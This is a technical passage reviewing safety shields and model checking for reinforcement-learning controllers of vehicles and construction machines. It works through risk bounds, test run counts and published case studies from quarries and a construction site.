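where γ is the discount factor for costs and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The paper gives the error term in slightly different forms in different places, but each of them contains Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.001 adds 0.2 to the bound, four times a 5% limit. To keep the addition below half a percentage point, the critic would need to be accurate to 0.000025 everywhere.

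The bound on the collision probability holds throughout training, but early on it may exceed 1 and so be uninformative. A critic that starts at zero underestimates the risk of entering by 0.02, which gives a bound of about 4. Until collisions correct the critic, the shield assigns no risk to entering, so the vehicle can enter at every visit. Starting with a budget below the real limit leaves some margin for such errors, but no budget blocks an action whose estimated risk is zero.

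The experiments used neural networks on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs per method. ProSh's average cost stayed below the permitted level throughout training on two tasks with a speed limit, and after a few steps on two tasks where a robot circles inside a boundary. On two tasks where a robot drives to a goal past hazards, the average also stayed below the permitted level, but on one of them the spread between runs extended above it. PPO-Saute, a method that stores a hard safety budget in the state, was safe on all the navigation tasks but earned very little reward on the two goal tasks. On one of the speed-limit tasks, it earned more reward than any other method, including ProSh.

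### Re-estimating the shield during training

An engineer often knows which events can happen on a site but not how likely they are. Brorholt and colleagues assume a finite model that lists every possible transition but not its probability. Their algorithm runs ordinary Q-learning and counts how often each transition occurs. After every 1,000 training runs, it uses the counts to calculate an interval for each probability, and the model checker PRISM computes a new shield from these intervals.

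A robust shield uses the worst probabilities within the intervals, and an optimistic shield uses the best. If an action's risk is estimated at between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it. In the standard setting, the shield is robust, looks 100 steps ahead and allows a risk of up to 5%. If no action meets that threshold, it allows every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

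A robust shield can block an action because there is little data about it, which prevents the learner from collecting the data needed to improve the shield. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner choose randomly from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps. In two of their five test environments, exploring only within the shield prevented the learner from finding better routes.

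In the pile example, suppose a crew repairs the vehicle after each collision and the shield pools the data from all visits. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, it takes about 2,050 entries to narrow the interval to 2% plus or minus 3 percentage points, which brings its upper end down to 5%. Random exploration produces about 2.5 entries per mission, so collecting this data takes some 820 missions and 41 collisions. From then on, the shield allows the vehicle to enter at every visit, because its threshold applies to each decision separately.

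The default method in the experiments narrows its intervals faster than Hoeffding's inequality but has no statistical guarantee. Every configuration was repeated 100 times. In most environments, the learned shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities, and unshielded learning was generally less safe.

How far the shield looked ahead greatly affected the final strategies. In the "gravity" environment, the learner collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. In "crossroads", it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip.

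| Look-ahead | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 25 steps | 22.16 | 21.5% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 steps | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

Both roads at the crossroads are 100 steps long, and the learner cannot turn back after taking one. A shield that looks only 75 steps ahead does not detect the danger in time. If the risk were the same at every step, the risk over 25 steps would already be about 12%, so the danger probably lies near the end of the road.

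Even with the standard settings, the 5% threshold did not limit the risk of a run to 5%. In a simulated encounter between two aircraft, 8.3% of runs under the finished strategy were unsafe. The shield rarely found an action that met the threshold, so it mostly used its fallback rule. Early experience also made frequently flown routes look safer than rarely flown ones, so a robust shield could force the learner to stay on a mediocre route.

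More frequent updates did not solve these problems. Updating every 250 runs instead of every 1,000 made the gravity environment completely safe but reduced the reward from 8.27 to −2.32. In an environment where an ant has to get past a predator, it lowered the reward and raised the share of unsafe runs from 4.5% to 9.7%.

### Learning a backup strategy as well

RECREG trains a task strategy to maximise the reward and, at the same time, a backup strategy to minimise the probability of a violation. The shield allows the task strategy's action if taking it and then following the backup strategy for the rest of the run keeps the risk of a violation below the threshold for that step. Otherwise the backup strategy chooses the action.

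The method covers regular safety properties, requirements whose violation a finite automaton can detect after finitely many steps. The three-second rule for the water-tank valve is an example. As with other temporal requirements, the learner works on the product of the model and the automaton.

Each strategy has its own Q-table. The backup's table penalizes violations without discounting over time, so a late collision counts as much as an early one. In the task strategy's table, a blocked action receives a value of zero. The theory assumes that rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible value and the learner stops proposing the action. An engineer who specifies penalties must first convert them to non-negative rewards. At the pile, a reward of minus one per time unit would give a blocked action a higher value than any permitted one.

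Goodall and Belardinelli describe three modes, which differ in how the shield obtains the risk:

- **Exact:** the engineer supplies all transition probabilities, and the shield works from the first training run.
- **Model-based:** the learner estimates the probabilities from counts and applies a model checker to the estimates.
- **Model-free:** further Q-tables, one for each number of steps left to look ahead, estimate the risk directly.

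The two learning modes also require a finite look-ahead long enough to reveal any action whose eventual risk exceeds the threshold.

The paper proves that the shield in the model-based mode is reliable with high probability once the learner has tried every action in every state often enough. If a 5% limit is divided evenly among the pile's 100 visits and the look-ahead is 100 steps, the proof's formula requires more than a trillion trials of each action in each state. One entry in 50 ends in a collision, so the learner would have caused billions of collisions by then. Such bounds are usually far too pessimistic, but the paper gives no other guarantee for the period before the estimates become accurate.

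The proof of convergence requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the actions that the shield is supposed to block, so a shield that worked perfectly from the start would violate this condition.

In tests on small grid worlds and control tasks, both learning modes reached the required safety level in almost all cases, and the exceptions were mainly larger models. These results are averaged over the last 100 training runs, so they exclude the violations at the start of training. A separate test compared the exact mode with ProbShield, which is also given all the probabilities but lets the learner divide its risk budget among the possible next states.

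| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: reward | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

Each method fell short of the requirement on one task, by no more than the reported variation. RECREG earned higher rewards than ProbShield on every task. Dividing the budget among next states allows better strategies in theory, but it also gives the learner many more choices, and Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower rewards to these extra choices.

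The method was also combined with DreamerV3, a neural-network learner that builds its own model of the environment, and tested on the Atari game *Seaquest*. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The combination collected more reward than the other learners and had a low violation rate. However, the guarantees for the tabular version apply to it only if the learned model is accurate enough.

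### Planning around a shield

A shield that corrects a finished strategy can leave a machine stuck. The vehicle at the gate waited forever because its Q-values were still calculated as if it could take the short cut. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this problem for Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that stores observed transitions as a model and replays them for additional updates.

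This shield does not learn what is safe, so the engineer must supply a list of possible transitions and a safety controller that specifies the safe actions in every state. The learner trains without a shield and can collide any number of times in simulation. When the machine is in use, the shield checks whether the learned strategy stays safe for the next *N* steps. If it doesn't, the shield makes a temporary copy of the Q-values for nearby states and updates the copy by simulating runs in which the safety controller replaces every unsafe action.

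For the vehicle at the gate, the updates would gradually raise the estimated times for the short cut and for waiting, since both now lead to more waiting. Once both exceed 4 time units, the vehicle takes the long road.

Jin and colleagues trained a learner on two small grids and then changed the obstacles. In one grid, new obstacles blocked the learned route. The learner got stuck with a simple shield that replaced unsafe moves with stopping, and also with the new shield at *N* = 0. With *N* = 1, it reached the goal but took on average 6.2% more steps than the shortest route, and with *N* = 2 it took 4.6% more. Looking further ahead increased the computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step.

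In the other grid, a gate was closed until the third time step. Stopping in front of it happened to be the best response, so the simple shield found the shortest route. The new shield took 5.8% more steps with *N* = 1, and a learner retrained with the gate took 35.4% more. Jin and colleagues point out that the simple shield would do badly if the gate stayed closed for longer.

If the safety controller is correct, no shielded run can violate the requirement. Finding the best safe route is harder. The paper's argument that shielded learning finds this route requires a complete model, stationary obstacles and a look-ahead that covers every reachable state.

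### Computing the shield while the machine runs

Computing a shield in advance requires calculating the risk for every state, including states the machine will never visit. Online shielding calculates only the risks needed for the next decisions. While the vehicle drives towards the pile, which may take several seconds, the computer lists the states in which the next decision could occur. It then calculates the risk of each action in those states over a limited number of steps. When the vehicle arrives, the computer already has the result for the current state and can discard the rest. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2021) applies this approach to models with random behaviour.

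The method saves memory and can take recent changes into account, such as a newly blocked road. However, the computer must finish its calculation before the next decision, and the engineer has to specify what the machine does if it doesn't. The time available also limits how far ahead the method can look, and the crossroads experiment shows that a short look-ahead can miss a danger.

When obstacles move, the number of positions a shield must consider grows quickly. In an example from Jin and colleagues, an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third step of a prediction, which is more than half of either of their grids. A shield that must avoid all of these cells leaves the machine little room to move, even though the obstacle can occupy only one of them at a time.

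### A library for probabilistic shields

Until recently, users of Tempest had to write their own code to connect its shields to a learning program. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that makes this connection. The engineer supplies a model with its probabilities, a safety requirement and a threshold. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results, so the engineer can change the threshold without recalculating them. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the actions with the lowest risk.

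Writing the model is usually the hardest part. For experiments, the library comes with MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds whose models can be generated automatically. The worlds include slippery tiles and opponents. If a world contains an opponent, the model becomes a stochastic game, and the shield is computed for the opponent's worst-case behaviour.

In one experiment, the learner had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. Pranger and Könighofer trained it with a shield at risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and also without a shield, averaging five training runs for each setting. With either threshold, it earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

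Both thresholds limit the risk of each step, not of a whole run. If 50 steps each carried the maximum risk, the total risk would be 39% with a threshold of 0.01 and 5% with a threshold of 0.001. The learner in this experiment was penalised for falling in, so it had a reason to stay well below the threshold that a learner minimising only time would lack.

In the other experiment, a learner had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. A shield with a threshold of zero allowed only actions after which the learner could always escape, and the learner soon reached the goal reliably. The unshielded learner never found an effective way to avoid the opponent. Both experiments used neural networks instead of Q-tables, but the shield only restricts the available actions, so it works with either.

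The current version stores every state of the model individually, which limits it to fairly small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to use more compact representations.

### The risk of finding out

All these methods need information about danger. A learner with no model and no safe fallback can get it only by acting, which may cause violations. Suppose entering is harmless and waiting is dangerous at one site, and the opposite is true at another. Before its first visit, the learner has the same information about both sites, so either choice is risky at one of them.

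Better statistics cannot remove this problem. The vehicle needs 149 entries without a collision to conclude with 95% confidence that the collision risk per entry is below 2%. If the risk is in fact 2%, this test has a 95% chance of detecting it, but only by causing at least one collision.

A safe fallback, as in Zuo and Stradi's method, limits how quickly the risk accumulates but does not reduce the number of trials needed. If the vehicle enters once on 5% of its missions and otherwise waits, the 149 entries take about 3,000 missions. At a true risk of 2% per entry, they still cause three collisions on average.

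A learner that knows only which transitions are possible can identify actions that never lead to a collision, but it cannot determine how dangerous the remaining actions are. Training in a simulator avoids real collisions, but a shield learned there uses the simulator's collision risk, which may differ from the risk on the site.

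## Checking the learned strategy

Penalties, limits and shields make a safe strategy more likely, but training does not guarantee that the resulting table is safe. Gu, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Strategy Synthesis and Compression for Multi-Agent Autonomous Systems*, give three reasons why even the actions with the best scores may fail. Nobody knows when the scores have converged, the simulated runs may not contain a rare event, and a reward that trades safety against performance may favor a strategy that sometimes fails. The engineer therefore has to check the finished strategy, either by simulating it many times or by using a model checker to examine every run it allows.

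### Fixing the strategy

The engineer first stops the updates and the exploration, so that the controller always takes the action with the lowest Q-value. Collision counts from training don't measure this fixed strategy, because the controller was still updating and exploring. Suppose a vehicle has learned to wait at every visit but still picks a random action on 5% of steps during training. It enters about 2.5 times per mission and collides on about 5% of missions, while the fixed strategy never collides.

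If the strategy randomises on purpose, it keeps its probabilities during testing, such as the 0.54 for the third entry under a 5% limit. If the controller is a mixture of stored strategies, each test run needs a new random draw from them.

Training runs can also make a strategy look safer than it is. A vehicle may enter on its last visit only because 50 training entries there happened to cause no collision. Those 50 entries helped to select the action, so a fair test of it requires new runs.

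Statistical model checking simulates these runs, counts the violations and computes a confidence interval for their probability. For the pile, the query could be

`Pr[<=200; 4000](<> Vehicle.Collided) under fast`

The check simulates 4,000 missions of up to 200 time units each under the strategy `fast`. A shorter time bound would cut off a cautious vehicle's later visits and miss any collisions during them.

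### What a clean test proves

If the violation probability is *p*, then *n* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After a test without violations, its upper end is therefore the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have a probability of exactly 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.025,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.025^{1/n}.$$

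With 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the risk is 0.37%. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% takes 3,688 clean runs. Since the lower end of the interval is zero, an engineer who only wants an upper limit can put the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. The limit is then roughly 3/*n* for *n* clean runs, and 2,995 runs are enough for 0.1%.

A good strategy can still fail such a test. If the true risk is 0.05%, half the limit, all 3,700 runs finish without a violation only 16% of the time. A test plan that allows one violation needs about 5,600 runs to support the same 0.1% limit, and one that allows two needs about 7,200. The engineer has to choose the plan in advance, because extending a test after each disappointing result raises the chance of a false pass.

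Strategies whose risk is close to the permitted limit are also hard to certify. The vehicle that enters on two visits has a risk of 3.96%, and with roughly 1,700 runs there is only a 50% chance of showing that this risk is below 5%.

Selecting among several strategies also weakens the evidence. Suppose an engineer trains 20 strategies, each with a true risk of 0.37%, and tests each on 1,000 runs. The chance that at least one has a clean record is 40%, compared with 2.5% for any single strategy. The engineer can correct for this by testing the selected strategy again on new runs, or by dividing the 2.5% by 20, which raises the upper limit on the risk after 1,000 clean runs from 0.37% to 0.67%.

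### Why the default test stops early

According to UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals*, a `Pr` query that does not specify a number of runs continues until the confidence interval is narrow enough for the precision setting ε. The tool calculates the interval after successive runs using the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact intervals for yes-or-no outcomes. With the default settings of 0.05 for both ε and the error probability α, it can stop after 72 runs if violations are rare, but it needs up to 411 if their probability is close to one half.

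After 72 clean runs, the formula gives an upper limit of 4.99%, so the default test supports only the claim that the risk is below 5%. A strategy that collides on 1% of missions has a 49% chance of producing 72 clean runs. According to UPPAAL, repeated identical outcomes can create false confidence, which a single different outcome may then undermine.

The engineer can specify more runs in the query or choose a smaller ε. The table compares the number of clean runs needed with the number of runs required by the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, a more general formula that does not account for how rare violations are.

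| Risk limit, or ε | Clean runs needed | Runs by Chernoff–Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 738 |
| 1% | 368 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 3,688 | 1.8 million |
| 0.01% | 36,887 | 184 million |

In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde and colleagues (2025) call a statistical model checker sound if its interval is no wider than 2ε and contains the true value with a probability above the stated confidence. That confidence describes how often the method is right over many tests, not the probability that a particular strategy is safe. No number of runs raises it to 100%, as *Statistical Model Checking for Priced Timed Automata* (2012) points out. In the Aalborg-to-Sydney example, the shield guarantees arrival within 60 minutes, but the simulation query can report only a probability above 0.99.

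### Rare-event simulation

If the acceptable risk is one in a million, showing that a strategy meets it takes 3.7 million runs without a failure. Estimating the risk takes many more runs, because they have to include enough failures to base the estimate on. Soltani and colleagues (2025) describe this as a common difficulty in simulating failures. Gu and colleagues mention importance sampling as a possible remedy. This method makes failures more frequent in the simulation and then corrects the result for the increase.

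Suppose a sensor fails with probability 0.000001 in each run, and each failure causes a collision. The engineer simulates a failure probability of 0.1 instead and counts each collision as 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001, of a collision. Estimating the risk with a standard error of 10% of its true value then takes about 900 runs instead of about 100 million.

A single failure hardly needs simulation, but the same correction works for long missions in which several unlikely events must coincide. Importance splitting is an alternative that does not change the probabilities. It copies runs that have come close to a violation and continues each copy separately. If a collision requires three successive events with a probability of 1% each, 10,000 runs per stage give an estimate of the overall one-in-a-million risk with a relative standard error of about 17%.

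Both methods depend on the engineer's idea of how failures happen. If the modified simulation concentrates on sensor failures and almost never produces a brake failure, the estimated risk can be low and its confidence interval misleadingly narrow.

### Checking every run

A model checker can instead explore all runs possible under the strategy. For the pile, the query is `A[] not Vehicle.Collided under fast`. When the controller has a choice, the checker follows only the action with the lowest Q-value, or every such action if there is a tie. It follows all choices of the environment, including every possible delay. If it finds a violation, it can return the run as a counterexample.

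This search is usually much smaller than solving the game, because the checker considers only the actions the controller would take. However, it gives only a yes-or-no answer. A vehicle that enters once fails the query, whether the collision risk is 2% or one in a billion. Checking a limit such as 5% requires simulation or a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM.

Gu and colleagues extended Uppaal Stratego to run this check on strategies learned by Q-learning, provided that the strategy does not observe clocks. Uppaal processes clock values in groups called zones, so the controller's choice must not change within a zone. The strategy `fast` qualifies because it observes only the number of visits and the vehicle's location. The query may still contain a time limit, such as finishing all tasks within two hours.

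UPPAAL offers an under-approximation that saves memory by skipping part of the state space, so a check that uses it can miss violations. If a model has clocks that stop, like `used` in the pile model, the checker may include impossible runs. A counterexample may then not be real, but a result of no violations remains valid.

### Verified plans for a quarry

Gu, Jensen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Strategy Synthesis for Multiple Autonomous Agents*, combine Q-learning with model checking in a method called MCRL. The method simulates runs, trains a Q-table on them and model-checks the resulting strategy. If the check fails, it trains again with more runs.

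The case study comes from Volvo Construction Equipment. Autonomous machines in a quarry carry stones from a pile to a primary crusher and then to a secondary crusher. The strategy determines where each machine goes and which task it does next, while the environment determines how long each task takes. The table compares MCRL with UPPAAL TIGA, a solver that searches the game directly, for three tasks at three places. The times are averages of five runs on a laptop.

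| Machines | Game solver | MCRL, built-in Q-learning | MCRL, external Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 s | 0.57 s | 2.0 s |
| 4 | 18.1 s | 2.2 s | 7.3 s |
| 5 | 53.8 min | 38.2 s | 53.0 s |
| 6 | Out of memory | 7.9 min | 14.8 min |

The ranking reversed when there were more tasks. With two machines and ten tasks, the game solver took 3.9 seconds, while the two versions of MCRL took 34 and 46 minutes. Fewer than 10% of the attempts produced a complete strategy. MCRL learned only from runs that finished every task, and random simulation rarely finishes all ten.

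The later method, MoCReL, also learns from failed runs. It allows joint tasks, such as a loader filling a truck, and events such as a low battery. Gu and colleagues generated 50 quarry models and required the machines always to deliver a set amount of stone eventually. To find a violation of such a requirement, the checker looks for a loop, a deadlock or an endless delay that the machines can reach without having delivered the stone. The learned strategies passed in 41 models. These are some of the results:

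| Machines and setting | Training runs | Training time | Strategy size | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loader, 2 trucks, 2 crushers | 200 | 14 s | 0.08 → 0.02 MB | Passed |
| 2 loaders, 4 trucks, 2 crushers | 2,000 | 65 min | 27 → 0.13 MB | Passed |
| 1 loader, 3 trucks, 6 crushers, fixed task times | 5,000 | 28 min | 103 → 0.05 MB | Passed |
| 1 loader, 2 trucks, 3 crushers | 100,000 | 4 h 48 min | 1.4 → 0.6 MB | Passed |
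| 1 loader, 3 trucks, 5 crushers | 100,000 | 15 min | 121 MB | Failed |
| 1 loader, 2 trucks, 2 crushers, 2 chargers | 100,000 | 3 h 28 min | 49 MB | Failed |

Variable task times can affect the amount of training needed more than the number of machines does. With fixed times, four machines and six crushers needed 5,000 training runs. With variable times, three machines and three crushers needed 100,000, because the machines could finish their tasks in many different orders.

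### Compressing the strategy

The sizes in the table fall because MoCReL deletes unused entries after a successful check. During the check, it marks every state and action that the model checker looks up. The unmarked entries belong to worse actions or to states that the machines never reach under the strategy, so removing them doesn't affect the result. The largest reduction left only 0.05% of the original size. In one model with six machines, the table shrank from almost 78,000 rows to fewer than 50, few enough for a person to read.

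Gu and colleagues prove that the compressed strategy still meets the requirement used in the check, but an engineer should rerun any other safety queries after compression. The search for an undelivered load stops once the stone has arrived, so it does not mark actions that the machines need only after delivery. The machines in the quarry models stop at that point, but a vehicle that has to drive home would still need instructions.

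Compression also removes information that might be useful outside the model. MoCReL's definition of a strategy allows every available action in a state that has no entry. The model checker accounts for this, but a real machine can reach a state that the model rules out. The controller therefore needs a default for missing entries, such as stopping, if that is safe.

### When verification fails

The counterexample shows what to change. If it passes through states that have no entry in the table, more training may help. If the strategy itself chose the harmful action, Gu and colleagues recommend examining the model and the reward function rather than simply adding runs.

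One example is a robot that has to catch a cat before it runs away. One possible mistake is to write `maxE` instead of `minE`, which makes the robot learn to waste time. Another is to reward a catch at any time, so the robot may arrive after the cat has left. The learner still produces a strategy in both cases, so the error is found only when the strategy is checked.

Simulation and exhaustive checking gave very different results for the quarry model with four machines and five crushers. Strategies trained on only 100 to 500 runs reached the goal in simulation with a probability above 97%, with no variation over ten repetitions. Yet even 100,000 training runs did not produce a strategy that passed the exhaustive check. This constant simulation result may mean that no test run failed, since 72 runs without a failure give an interval from 95% to 100%, with a midpoint of 97.5%. A test of that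 size could easily miss a failure that occurs in 1% of runs.

Repeated attempts weaken a statistical check because an unsafe strategy may eventually pass by luck, which cannot happen with an exhaustive check. However, every attempt may fail, and MCRL can miss a safe strategy that exists. Gu and colleagues suggest using counterexamples to guide the next round of training. The engineer can also add a shield, simplify the task, or claim only a statistical limit.

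### Faults outside both checks

Simulation and model checking both examine the model. MCRL, for example, assumes that the machines can communicate and that a separate system prevents collisions with moving obstacles. Its guarantee covers the order of the tasks, but not a failure of the collision-prevention system.

**A wrong model** shows up on the site as events that are impossible in the model or happen more often than it predicts. The engineer can replay site logs through the model, check that every recorded step is possible, and compare the recorded frequencies with the predicted ones. Suppose the model puts the other machine close to the pile on 20% of visits, but a log of 400 visits shows it there 112 times. The expected number is 80, with a standard deviation of 8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

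Counting collisions on the site is a much slower test. At one mission a day, 3,700 missions without a collision take ten years. Repeating the simulation with less favourable probabilities is more practical. If the risk per entry is 4% instead of 2%, the strategy with two entries has a collision risk of 7.8%, which exceeds a 5% limit.

Timing differences can come from the simulator's defaults. UPPAAL draws a delay from a uniform distribution if the model sets an upper bound on it, and from an exponential distribution otherwise. Suppose the vehicle spends at most 2 time units at the pile and the other machine arrives at an average rate of 0.1 per time unit. The other machine arrives during 9.4% of stays if their lengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and during 18.1% if the vehicle always stays for 2 time units. An exhaustive check covers both cases, as long as the bounds are right.

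Real controllers also need time to compute and to move the brakes. At 5 metres per second, a delay of 0.4 seconds adds 2 metres before braking begins. If the model omits such delays, actions occur later in the site log than in the model, often with violations close to a deadline or a minimum distance. The engineer can expose these faults by measuring the delays, adding them to the model as uncontrollable steps and repeating both checks, then running the actual control computer against the simulator.

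**Sensor errors** lead to decisions that fit the sensor reading but not the situation. Neither check finds a risk for the vehicle that waits whenever `near` is true, because the model gives the strategy the actual value of `near`. But if the sensor misses 1% of the cases in which the other machine is close, the vehicle collides on about 2% of its missions.

An independent camera can reveal the discrepancy. Before the vehicle goes to the site, the engineer can add a separate variable for the sensor reading, let the strategy use only that variable, and simulate realistic errors. An exhaustive check needs a limit on these errors, such as no more than two wrong readings in a row, because otherwise it will include cases where the sensor fails at every visit.

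States that the learner never visited are dangerous if the table started with zeros, because untried actions keep that value and appear to carry no penalty. An exhaustive check finds such a state if the model can reach it under the strategy, but misses states that arise only on site, for instance when an operator moves a vehicle by hand and restarts it. The fault then appears as an abrupt or arbitrary decision after the interruption. To look for such faults, the engineer can start test runs from random states and record every lookup that finds no entry or an entry with very few training visits.

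### Testing a shield

The million-run test of the sampled shields used random actions because a trained controller rarely chooses a dangerous one. Suppose a shield fails to block a dangerous action in a state that occurs in 1% of runs, and a trained controller chooses that action there 1% of the time. Only one run in 10,000 would expose the failure, so 3,700 runs would have a 31% chance of finding it. A controller that chooses at random between two actions would expose it in one run in 200, so 3,700 runs would almost certainly find it.

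Random driving may rarely reach states that require skill, such as high speed late in a mission. The engineer can therefore let the trained controller drive for a random length of time and then switch to random actions.

A more aggressive test is to train a learner to cause collisions using only the actions that the shield allows. A query such as `maxE(collided) ... under safe` does this by rewarding collisions. If the learner finds one, the simulated run shows the gap in the shield. Finding none supports the shield but doesn't prove that it prevents all collisions, since this learner can also miss rare events.

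## A construction site: throughput against safety

Ali and colleagues published two studies of the construction site in 2025. The June study minimises time, and the September study adds safety rules. Both are part of Mälardalen University's *SIMCON System of Intelligent Connected Machines for Construction*, a project that aims to reduce climate impact and work injuries. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their mission times to show how much the safety rules reduce throughput, the amount of material moved per unit of time.

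### Minimising time alone

In the June study, a digger, a loader and a transporter have to move 1,000 tons from the digging site to a dump. A central program, the executor, starts the machines and stops them when they have moved the full 1,000 tons. Each machine is a timed automaton, and clocks that run at different rates represent the size of the pile and the charge of each battery. A battery drains at one rate while the machine travels and at another while it works.

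The loader starts when the pile holds enough for at least two scoops and the transporter is in place. The transporter leaves when it is full. A machine whose charge falls below 20% drives to the charging station, which has room for one machine at a time. The learned choices that the study describes all concern charging. A machine can charge early to avoid a queue, or swap its battery for a charged spare if one is available.

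The learning query minimises the mission time, with a limit of 5,000 time units per run. It lists 13 discrete variables and nine continuous ones. One of the discrete variables is the transporter's load, which grows continuously while the loader works. Treating the load as discrete does little harm if the machines mostly decide when the transporter is empty or full. Otherwise, it splits the training data into many entries with one sample each.

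The machines took 1,455 time units to move the material without a strategy and 915 with the learned one, a 37% reduction. Throughput rose from 0.69 to 1.09 tons per time unit. The digger and the loader spent much less time waiting, although the transporter still had some idle periods.

The study's query simulates a single run, so the comparison appears to rest on one run with the strategy and one without. Task order and queues at the charger can change from run to run, but Ali and colleagues do not report how much the results varied. Without a strategy, the simulator chooses at random whenever a machine has a choice. The 37% is therefore an improvement over random charging decisions, and a sensible charging schedule might achieve part of it.

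### Six safety contracts

Ali and colleagues wrote six safety contracts for the September study. Each contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee that must hold whenever the assumption does.

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | A machine is working with less than 20% charge | It goes to a safe state |
| Charging queue | The charging station is occupied | At most one machine waits for it |
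| Before loading | The loader is working | The transporter is in position |
| After loading | The transporter is full | It stops loading and leaves within one time unit |
| Pile | The digger or the loader is at the pile | They are not both there |
| End of mission | The machines have reached the target or broken a contract | All machines return to the home site |

In Wiltsche's heating contract, the assumption was a condition on the environment, that windows stay closed for long enough. Most assumptions in the table are instead triggers for applying a rule. They don't include the conditions the machines rely on, such as a correct battery reading, so an engineer has to write those down separately.

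The battery contract is stricter in the model than in the table. The model records a violation as soon as a machine works with less than 20% charge, with no time allowed for it to stop. A digger that reaches 19% in the middle of a scoop violates the contract, so a safe strategy has to send it to charge beforehand.

The contracts also cover only the hazards that someone listed. *Constellation-level Variability Modeling for Safety Constraint Refinement in System of Systems*, by Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and Ali, builds on a process called SOSoS, which uses an established hazard-analysis method to examine different combinations of machines.

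### How the model enforces the contracts

The September study combines four mechanisms:

- **Guards** stop the loader, for instance, from starting before the transporter is available.
- **Monitor automata** watch the machines, one for each contract. A monitor starts in a location called "Safe" and moves to "Unsafe" when the machines break its contract.
- **Penalties** add to the cost of training runs that contain a violation.
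- **Early termination** ends the mission after a violation. The executor moves to a failure location and recalls the machines.

If a guard made a violation impossible, the monitor would have nothing to detect. Ali and colleagues report that, without a strategy, the digger and the loader were at the pile together in about a quarter of the missions. The guards in that model therefore did not prevent such meetings, and the learned strategy had to avoid them.

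Ali and colleagues don't report the size of the penalty for a violation, so it is unclear whether the penalty outweighs any time saved by ending a mission early. The learning query also has no `under` clause, so no shield restricted the learner. The resulting strategy, `Safe2`, is therefore only penalised, and evidence of its safety has to come from testing.

### What the tests support

Ali and colleagues tested the contracts with statistical model checking over 3,000 time units. Without a strategy, the machines broke the battery contract in 78 of 327 runs (24%, 95% confidence interval 19% to 29%). Under `Safe2`, the machines completed 72 runs for each of the six contracts without a violation. They also moved 2,000 units of material in about 600 time units.

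For the battery contract, the improvement over random choice is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the risk of a violation had stayed at 19%, the probability of 72 runs without a violation would be about 2 in 10 million.

The safety of the new strategy is much less certain, because 72 clean runs are compatible with a risk of up to 5% per mission. At one mission a day, that would allow a violation of the same contract about every three weeks. Each query also covers only one contract, so if all six risks were at their upper limits, up to 30% of missions could contain a violation. A single query for a violation of any contract would have reduced this limit to 5% with 72 clean runs, or to 0.1% with about 3,700.

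For the pile contract without a strategy, the study reports an interval from 0.223363 to 0.298507 but no run counts. The battery interval runs from 0.193363 to 0.288507, so the lower ends differ by exactly 0.03 and the upper ends by exactly 0.01. Separate tests would hardly ever produce intervals whose ends match in their last four decimal places. The pile interval is also too narrow for the default test, because an interval of that width would take about 550 runs and the default test never needs more than 411. A copying error is one possible explanation, and the "quarter of missions" figure is not reliable enough to use until the run counts are available.

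The baseline also limits the conclusions. `Safe2` differs from random choice both because it is learned and because its training included the contracts. A strategy that minimises only time might also keep the batteries charged, because a stranded machine delays the mission. Or it might break the contracts more often than random choice does, as the vehicle at the pile did. Ali and colleagues could have tested this by adding the monitors to the June model and counting violations under the June strategy.

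### Why the mission times are not comparable

The June strategy moved 1.09 tons per time unit, and the September strategy moved about 3.3. The September model probably has different loads, speeds or distances, because its contracts only forbid actions and cannot make machines travel faster or carry more.

Subtracting one time from the other would therefore be meaningless. Scaled to 1,000 tons, the September mission takes 300 time units, which would make the throughput loss −615.

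### A comparison that would measure the loss

To measure throughput loss, the engineer needs several strategies on one model:

- **Random choice** shows how much any learning helps.
- **A cost-only strategy**, trained to minimise time, is the reference for the loss.
- **Penalised strategies**, trained with several penalties, show which exchanges between time and violations a penalty can reach.
- **A constrained strategy** shows the time at the limit the site manager has set.
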